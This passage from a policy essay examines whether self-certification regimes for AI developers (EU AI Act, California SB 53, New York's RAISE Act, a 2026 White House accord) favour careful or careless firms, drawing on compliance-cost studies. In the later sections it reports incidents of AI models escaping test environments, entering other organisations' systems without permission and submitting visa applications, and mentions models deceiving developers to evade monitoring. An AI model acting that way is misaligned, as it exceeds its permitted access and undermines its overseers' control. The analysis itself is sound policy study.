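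Gujarat's regulator also already had powers that it was known to use. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten. It could close plants that failed to submit an audit, though around 30% still submitted none. Connecticut's pilot gives its verifiers no comparable powers. A developer that expects a bad verdict can stay out of the pilot and lose only some evidence that it might have used in court.

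## Which firms leave when compliance costs rise

A developer can ignore a voluntary pilot such as Connecticut's, but it can escape a compulsory rule only by leaving the market the rule covers. Economists have tracked which firms left after several new laws, and a few also had some measure of how careful those firms were. The work of those few is the most direct evidence on whether careful or careless firms survive.

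### The same bill for a small firm and a large one

Suppose that a law costs every company $2 million a year in lawyers, reports and audits, and that companies normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit.

| Company's revenue | Bill as a share of revenue | Profit before the law | Profit after the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 20% | $1 million | A loss of $1 million |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | $1 billion | $998 million |

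If neither lost any customers, the small company would have to raise its prices by 20 per cent to keep its profit, and the large one by 0.02 per cent.

A careful company and a careless one of the same size would lose the same $2 million. A fixed declaration cost therefore drives out small firms, and it drives out careful firms disproportionately only if they tend to be small. Careful firms could tend to be either large or small. A large company has more reputation to lose and can afford a safety department, but a small one may have founders who left a larger rival because they thought it took too many risks.

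In practice, compliance costs usually grow with company size, but more slowly than revenue. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies report on their internal controls, the checks meant to prevent false accounts. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* puts the median audit fee in 2003 at 0.64% of revenue for the smallest listed companies, worth under $75 million, and 0.07% for those worth over $1 billion. A year later, the medians for companies that filed the new reports were 1.14% and 0.13%. Fees as a share of revenue nearly doubled for both groups, but the increase was 0.5 percentage points for the smaller companies and about 0.06 for the larger ones.

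Some compliance costs grow with output, so they give large firms little advantage. Quality-assurance rules, for example, account for an estimated 41% of the cost of steel in American nuclear plants, and a company that builds twice as much pays twice as much to comply.

### Apps that disappeared after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps usually disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did around the time the law took effect. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year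 later.

The apps that left were mostly small, making up a third of the store but only about 3% of usage. They also seem to have been less careful on average. Among apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The apps that left had also received fewer updates.

The permissions an app requests are a rough measure of care, because a map app needs its user's location and may handle it well. Apps that collect sensitive data also need more work to comply, so a high safety cost could have driven them out even if their developers were conscientious. Still, this is one of the few studies of exit with any measure of conduct, and it suggests that the law drove out intrusive apps faster than harmless ones.

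The law probably did not cause most of the departures, however. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was clearing out its store at the time. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then began its first large removal of outdated apps in ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which lost abandoned apps steadily because it had always charged developers $99 a year, had no similar drop.

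Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies but thought the changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law. In the following year 42.1% of apps by EU developers left, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They attribute the similar exit rates to the law's reach beyond Europe, but a worldwide purge by Google would produce the same pattern. A purge would also explain why neglected apps were more likely to leave, and perhaps why intrusive ones were too, since Google had threatened to remove apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy.

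The evidence that the law discouraged new apps is stronger. Google's store had been gaining about 200,000 a quarter, and by late 2018 that had halved. Janßen and colleagues found a similar fall in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that they had already built. (One in seven had withdrawn an existing app because of the new requirements and costs.)

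The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall, so the missing apps included some that would have succeeded. Apps launched after the law were somewhat less likely to request sensitive permissions (44%, against roughly 50% before), but that share was already falling. Nobody can check how careful the developers of the unlaunched apps would have been.

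### Companies that stopped reporting to investors

Some American companies responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by "going dark", meaning they stopped filing public accounts although investors could still trade their shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* counts 198 such companies in 2003, up from 67 the year before. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, attribute the jump largely to the Act. Many were in financial trouble or wanted to save the cost of compliance, but others had weak governance, and their insiders seem to have wanted to escape scrutiny.

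We can't tell these motives apart by firm size alone. Another study compared American companies with foreign ones that the Act did not cover, and found that small American companies became more likely to sell themselves to private buyers in the year after it passed. Larger companies showed little change. Eric Talley, one of the researchers, said in a USC Gould announcement that the law may have burdened entrepreneurs, or it may have protected investors by encouraging small firms with accounting problems to leave the stock market.

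Yang, Carr and colleagues (2013) measured governance directly in their study of how the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affected the attractiveness of American capital markets to foreign firms. Foreign companies that gave up their American registration had weaker governance on average than those that kept it. This study comes closer than any other here to the right comparison, because it has a measure of care for both the firms that left and those that stayed.

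According to *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, the firms that left had also grown more slowly, needed less capital and had poorer share returns than the firms that stayed. A company that doesn't need money from American investors gains little by staying, even if its accounts are honest. Departures also jumped after 2007, when the American regulator made leaving easier, so the cost of the Act can't be the only reason. Both studies could be right, since weak governance and slow growth may well go together.

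In this case, the firms that left were probably less careful than those that stayed, which is the reverse of selection by survival. The small economic model predicts this for a strict regime. An outside auditor had to check a company's internal controls, and executives who knowingly signed false accounts risked prison, so the expected penalty for a careless company was high. The companies that went dark escaped some supervision but stayed in business, as an AI developer might if it withdrew from a strict market and sold its models elsewhere.

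### Rules that protect the firms already there

New paperwork can also reduce the number of firms that leave. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American plants that make Portland cement, the binding ingredient of concrete, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amendments required operating permits, monitoring equipment and written compliance plans. They also made anyone building a new plant pay for an extra round of environmental certification, which industry sources estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. But the EPA took 12 years to issue final limits for the newly regulated pollutants, and Ryan knew of no firm that had changed its production process in response to the amendments. The amendments therefore raised the declaration cost but hardly changed the safety cost.

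In data covering 1980 to 1999, 51 plants closed before 1990 and six afterwards. The number of new plants fell from 15 to four. Ryan estimated the cost of entry from firms' choices, using a model in which each firm considers what its rivals might do when deciding whether to build, expand or close. The average cost of entry, excluding the plant's production capacity, rose from about $183 million to $223 million, or 22%. When Ryan simulated a typical established market, the higher entry cost raised the largest firm's profit by 6% and prices by about 1.4%.

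Ryan's estimate of the increase in entry costs is several times the industry's own estimate of the cost of the paperwork, perhaps because certification also causes delay and uncertainty. But Ryan's margin of error is wide enough to include the lower figure. The cement business was also in a slump before 1990, with prices falling by 38% in real terms during the 1980s. American cement consumption grew by 28% in the eight years after 1990, which would have reduced closures even without the law. Ryan reports that allowing for a steady trend made no difference, but a steady trend describes a slump and recovery poorly.

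Ryan distinguished cement plants by their capacity, not by how much they polluted, so the study doesn't show whether the law kept out clean plants or dirty ones. Its findings on entry are the most relevant to which firms survive. If careless firms are already in the market when a rule arrives, expensive paperwork may protect them from careful newcomers.

Europe's privacy law seems to have helped large firms in a different way. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular sites through repeated visits from a French connection during 2018. A week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors than before. Three quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline.

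The concentration score is the sum of the squares of vendors' percentage market shares, so ten vendors with 10% each would score 1,000 and a monopoly would score 10,000. The score for all web vendors rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and the score for advertising vendors rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen.

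Websites don't seem to have chosen these companies because they were more careful. Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's system for passing on users' consent choices, so using them created extra compliance work. France's privacy regulator later fined Google a total of €250 million and Facebook €60 million over cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. Websites may have found the largest vendors more useful, or assumed that a well-known name was safer legally. Johnson and colleagues didn't measure how careful the vendors were, or whether any that lost customers closed.

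The effect also faded. By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration was back to its old level, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so website owners may have concluded that they could return to their old practices. But vendor use had been growing for years and would probably have risen anyway. Privacy compliance vendors gained most, and their use more than doubled. The leading one was TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe.

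Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site could risk a large fine for a small market. An AI developer with few European customers would face the same risk, and might withdraw from Europe whether or not it was careful.

### What AI rules cost a developer

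The best-known compliance cost estimates for the EU's AI Act date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. A study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system if it didn't already have one, and about €71,000 a year to run it.

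The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, used such figures to warn that a small business could have to pay up to €400,000, which would cut profits by 40% at a firm with a turnover of €10 million. The Center put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that, in reaching this total, the Center had applied costs meant for high-risk systems much too widely, and that many companies already did some of the required work.

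Neither side estimated what a frontier developer would pay, because the EU added its rules for general-purpose models later. Estimates for American state laws are even harder to apply. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites California's estimate of about $55 billion for the initial cost of its 2018 privacy law, but that is a total for all the businesses the law covered. It also cites an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a board that would have set standards for children's use of AI, under an early version of a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The state, not developers, would have paid for the board.

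Rough comparisons show that the largest companies can afford compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. If a frontier developer's paperwork cost €40 million, a hundred times the highest European figure, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with sales of €10 billion. Developers that only just fall under the rules can also afford substantial costs. O'Keefe and Frazier note that 10^26 computing operations, a threshold commonly used in American proposals, corresponded to about $100 million of training costs in 2023. A $2 million compliance bill would add 2% to the cost of one such training run.

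Compliance can cost a large company much more than this. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate by the bank HSBC that it was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on preventing financial crime, equivalent to a quarter of the operating budget of its American business. But HSBC stayed in business, and much of that money presumably paid for checking customers and transactions, which is closer to a safety cost than a declaration cost.

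Paperwork alone is therefore very unlikely to drive out a frontier developer. Delay, the main burden of safety in the race models, is a more serious threat. If an AI model would bring in $5 billion a year, a one-month delay would cost over $400 million in sales, about 200 times the $2 million paperwork bill. Cheaper paperwork would not remove the advantage a developer gains by skipping the tests.

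A smaller company, such as a start-up that adapts a frontier model for hospitals, may have revenue closer to the $10 million in the first example, and a few hundred thousand dollars could decide whether it survives. Newcomers to the frontier might also face costs above the official estimate, as cement makers may have done. None of the estimates show whether these companies are more or less careful than the established ones.

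### When AI does the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that compliance costs will fall because AI agents will do much of the work. Agents could track changes in the law, file transparency reports, train employees and answer regulators' questions. They could also do some of the safety work, such as probing a model for weaknesses, running standard tests and defending the developer's computers against intruders.

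Other costs would remain. An agent can't guard a data centre in person, and some tests require people by design. If a law made developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, software couldn't shorten the wait. For these reasons they disagree with the law professor Paul Ohm, who expects the cost of complying with most regulations to fall almost to zero.

In the small economic model, high compliance costs drove out the careful firm. The table starts from that case, in which the certificate is worth $40 million a year and the expected penalty for a false declaration is $10 million, and then shows the results as compliance costs fall.

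| Case (millions of dollars a year) | Declaration cost | Safety cost | Careful firm | Careless firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive paperwork | 15 | 30 | −5 | 15 |
| AI does the paperwork | 1 | 30 | 9 | 29 |
| AI also does most of the safety work | 1 | 8 | 31 | 29 |

Automating the paperwork makes the careful firm profitable, but the careless firm still earns $20 million more. The careful firm's profit may not last. If lower costs attract new competitors and the value of the certificate falls by the same $14 million, the careful firm returns to a loss of $5 million. It earns more than the careless firm only in the last row, where the safety cost drops below the expected penalty. Which firms survive depends much more on whether AI makes testing and security cheap than on whether it makes reports cheap.

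Automation might also make lying easier. A careful firm can describe tests it ran, but a careless one now has to invent records that agree with one another, which takes effort and risks mistakes. An AI agent could produce hundreds of pages of consistent but false documents at almost no cost. The chance of exposure, p, would then fall unless regulators checked the declarations against evidence the firm could not write itself.

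One proposal in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* could make this worse if a government adopted it carelessly. Under it, firms that properly use an approved compliance system might get lighter inspections, or a court might presume that they had obeyed the law. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to a firm that gave the system misleading information or manipulated it into a favourable verdict, but lighter inspections reduce the chance that anyone discovers the misconduct.

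One proposal is an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. For example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models without permission would start only after the government found an automated system that could identify the models it covered. The system would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every firm. A cap like this would protect small developers by limiting their compliance costs, whereas the thresholds in current laws exempt small firms altogether.

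Under the trigger, no rule takes effect until the system exists. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous capabilities might arrive before then. In the meantime, careless developers would keep their full cost advantage. Once in force, the rule could be harder to cheat than a declaration, because the system would examine the model itself. The developer would still have to hand over the right model, and the model would have to behave as it normally does.

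Regulators can use AI too. O'Keefe and Frazier discuss agents that would help officials draft rules and answer companies' questions. An agent could also compare every safety report with the developer's test logs, whereas an official might have time to read only a few reports. If the law gave regulators access to the logs, this would raise p for careless firms and add almost nothing to careful firms' costs.

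## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

A regulator's AI agent can check a safety report against test logs only if the developer must write the report and hand over the logs. The rules that AI developers faced in December 2026 mostly required the report. They differed in who wrote the standard, who checked compliance and how large the penalty was for a false declaration.

### Five regimes

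The European Union's AI Act contains the plainest form of self-certification. A company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of these systems, the company follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the EU's CE mark on the product. Nobody else examines the system before it goes on sale, except for some biometric products. National authorities can inspect it later and fine the company.

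These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would check themselves against were late. The EU moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. There is therefore no record yet of how AI companies behave under internal control.

The EU has had separate rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show that it obeys them by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own safety framework, follows it and reports to the Commission's AI Office. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in another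 way that it does. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. But the law does not set the thresholds, so each developer chooses its own, much as members of Responsible Care chose their own targets for reducing waste.

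Lawmakers had considered stricter versions. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* mentions earlier proposals for third-party audits and a compulsory "kill switch". One draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

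New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it uses the same language and size thresholds as California's law on safety frameworks. The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will receive developers' reports and can write further reporting rules. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them.

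The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the loosest of the five. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

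The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies therefore have to hire the auditors a month before they have to settle what the controls must achieve. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January as well. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

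| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Largest fine | Who falls under it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, internal control (from December 2027) | EU law, with details from European standards bodies | The company, then national authorities if they choose to inspect | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger | Sellers of most high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice (since August 2025) | Independent experts wrote the Code, and each developer writes its own framework | The developer, outside evaluators in some cases, and the AI Office | The same, under the Act | Developers that sign |
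| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The developer | The developer, and the attorney general if he sues | $1 million per violation | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; the main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer, a new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as in California |
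| White House accord (since September 2026) | Each company | An internal team, an auditor the company hires and a board committee | None | Six companies that signed |

### What a false declaration costs

In the example at the start, a proper testing and security programme costs $100 million. A developer in California that skips the programme and publishes a false statement risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Legislature. That maximum is about an hour's sales for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. Even if the state caught every false statement, it would have to prove at least 100 violations for the fines to match the $100 million saved.

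The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeated violation. The amendment of March 2026 cut both figures by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The governor had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the terms of the small model, the state kept the penalty F low but may have raised p, the chance of exposure, because the new office will have staff to read the reports, though reading them may not uncover a lie.

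The EU can impose much larger fines. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, so honesty would be cheaper if the Commission caught more than one false declaration in three and imposed the maximum. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the Commission would need to catch more than one in twelve. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers for only a few months.

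F also includes lost customers and lawsuits, though New York's Act gives private parties no right to sue under it. And p may be higher than it looks, because SB 53 provides for employees to report dangers. An employee with access to the test results is much better placed than an official to notice that a published summary is wrong.

Both state laws also have gaps. California does not punish a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it may also protect a company whose safety culture has weakened so gradually that its managers believe what they sign. The reasonableness requirement limits this protection, since a court could find that the managers should have known the statement was misleading.

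The threshold for reporting is high too. In California a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and in New York it will have 72 hours. When a model escapes its developer's control or somebody steals its weights, the event counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

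Most of the incidents that prompted the accord would not meet that threshold. By the end of September, Mascellino recounts, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Neither state law would have required a report unless somebody was hurt or the behaviour pointed to a much larger danger.

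### A threshold that can miss frontier models

California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. That threshold was a reasonable stand-in for capability when the legislatures chose it, but it is a poor one now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Better algorithms had done more than extra computing power to improve the models.

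The California law still covers Anthropic. A company that has ever trained a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and it must have a framework if it also has $500 million in revenue. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the company has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model. A covered company could therefore release its most capable model without a report if the training stayed under the threshold. In practice, Anthropic has continued to publish long test reports for its models.

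Since before the law existed, AI companies have been deciding for themselves which of their models are frontier models. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for a model's safety report, saying the model was not a frontier one.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a model is above the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude had typically been too high. Developers therefore also certify whether the rules apply to them. California's legislators seem to have foreseen this problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

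The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs in its most dangerous class, and the Commission can add models on other grounds. The EU rule will cover more models than the American one, including some that are efficient but powerful and some that are merely large.

Testing what a model can do would avoid the problem. The US government has adopted such a test under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, its thresholds or the list of models it covers. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing. There is a case for keeping the test's contents secret, since Volkswagen's engineers could write their cheating software only because they knew the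 test schedule in advance, but this hardly justifies hiding which companies must be tested.

### Who accepted and who declined

State laws are mandatory, but the Code and the accord are voluntary, as the White House commitments of 2023 were. The table shows which large developers accepted each. For the EU Code, it uses the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories.

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord, 2026 |
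| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Did not sign | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not on the list | Signed |

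Meta's record looks like what the economic models would predict of a careless firm, since it refused to sign the Code, which is backed by fines, but drafted the accord, which carries no fines. However, Meta said it refused because the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Google signed while warning that the European rules could slow AI down. xAI said that the parts of the Code outside the safety chapter would harm innovation. A developer can dislike a copyright rule without being careless about safety, and xAI accepted the safety chapter, which is the only one that deals with catastrophic risk.

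Nothing in the record suggests that Microsoft and Amazon refused the accord out of carelessness. Their leaders attended the lunch at which the others agreed to it, and both companies had already signed the stricter European Code. In theory, a lax certificate is worth least to a company whose customers already trust it, so careful firms may stay out of the scheme. That could explain why these two large suppliers to business refused, but it is only a guess.

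A developer's support for SB 53 is also some evidence that it intends to comply, because a company that expects to cheat gains little by backing a law against it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named among the supporters. Two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three other trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. The committee added that some groups might not have had time to react to recent changes. Backing the law can also serve an established company's commercial interests because, as in the cement industry, paperwork is a heavier burden for newcomers. However, the $500 million revenue test exempts the smallest newcomers from most of the paperwork.

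### Studies that score the promises

In Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023 commitments, the seven companies that signed in July, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. The early signers may have been more careful, but they were also the companies that trained large models. The September group included Adobe and Salesforce, for which promises about dangerous capabilities mattered less.

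The study includes only signatories, so it can show how far companies kept their promises but not whether they would have done the same things without promising. Some indicators reward what the leading developers were already doing in 2023, such as hiring outsiders to attack their models before release.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, grades developers whether or not they have signed any commitments. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of eight outside experts then gave the grades.

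| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company did better than a D for its plans to keep control of systems smarter than people.

Critics have reasonable complaints about the index. The institute has a cause to promote, and low grades for every company help that cause, although the institute does not choose the grades. Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition left out much of the company's safety work. Some of the low marks for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba may be due to their not answering the questionnaire. The experts also judge whether plans for controlling superintelligence are adequate, which nobody can yet check.

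Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best features of all twelve would have scored 52%, so most of the companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying their rivals.

A simpler test, which applies equally to every company, is whether it published what it had promised on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including most of the large developers, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft in time and said that the final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, some weeks before it published a model card. It described the early release as experimental, and when a group of British parliamentarians accused it of breaking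 the Seoul commitments, it replied that it was meeting them. These failures were small and the companies later corrected them, but they are the easiest kind to detect because anyone can see that a document is missing.

### Promises that developers have loosened

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Under SB 53, it may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. From then on, the state enforces the new version.

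OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The company also stopped tracking a model's ability to persuade people as a danger under the framework, and now addresses it through its rules for users.

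Anthropic has loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy at least twice. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied a stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that hold the model weights. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known pledge, to stop training more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The new version does require more disclosure, adding regular risk reports and outside review of some of them.

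Google DeepMind already states in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, so it did not need to remove such a pledge.

All three companies have therefore made their promises conditional on their rivals' behaviour, and the race models put a careful developer in the same position. Kaplan's explanation is close to Shleifer's argument that competition erodes ethical standards that are expensive to keep. A careful firm has adopted a standard that is cheaper to meet, though no careful firm has closed.

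Anthropic may also have changed its policy because it learned that its rules were badly designed, in which case it ought to have changed them. It wrote the first version in 2023, when nobody knew what the tests for dangerous abilities would look like. Both competition and learning may explain the changes, and we can't tell them apart by timing because developers were racing and learning in the same years.

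Counting revisions is also unfair to companies that made precise promises, because a developer with a vague framework has nothing specific to loosen. If journalists and campaigners punish companies that retreat from a clear commitment but ignore those that never made one, other developers have an incentive to promise very little.

### An alleged breach in California

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it classed as "high" for cybersecurity, meaning the model might be able to help with serious attacks. The group said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

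OpenAI denied this. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown the second ability. It said it was confident that it complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading is the natural one if the framework's text did not mention the condition. But OpenAI's argument does not have to be the best reading to succeed. The company wrote the standard, and the law excuses a statement that is reasonable and made in good faith, so a court would probably give some weight to what the company says it meant. That exception applies only to statements, however. A separate clause punishes a developer for failing to comply with its framework, so OpenAI would still have to show that it had complied. Morrison Foerster's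 *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law, so a watchdog can only complain.

Even if the attorney general had won, the fine for the violation would have been at most $1 million. Disputes like this may have a more lasting effect on how developers write their frameworks, because a company's lawyers will then want fewer firm commitments and more room for interpretation.

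The case also shows that publication raises p a little. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework and the model's safety classification. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower, outsiders would have had little to compare.

### Incidents and the Federal Trade Commission

The accord's language on models that enter other people's systems responds to incidents that summer. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety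 concerns the day before the signing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. Both reports could be accurate, since a company may ignore one warning and act on a later one.

Within two weeks, Anthropic had an embarrassing incident of its own. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that this prompted the first action of the administration's new AI task force. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The accord gives the task force no penalties to impose.

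These cases are hard to use as a measure of care. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are the signatories with known incidents, partly because they announced them. Another developer might have had no incidents, might not have looked for them, or might have kept quiet. As with the car makers that somebody happened to test, the companies with known incidents are not a fair sample of all those that have had them.

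In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which had punished TRUSTe, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said that the investigation could impose significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

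Neither company has been shown to have deceived anybody. The investigation matters for self-certification because the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which does not depend on any AI law. A company that falsely announces that it has met the accord could be deceiving its customers, so it might be penalised even though the accord itself carries no penalty. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company for breaking it.

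### Do the companies that sign behave better?

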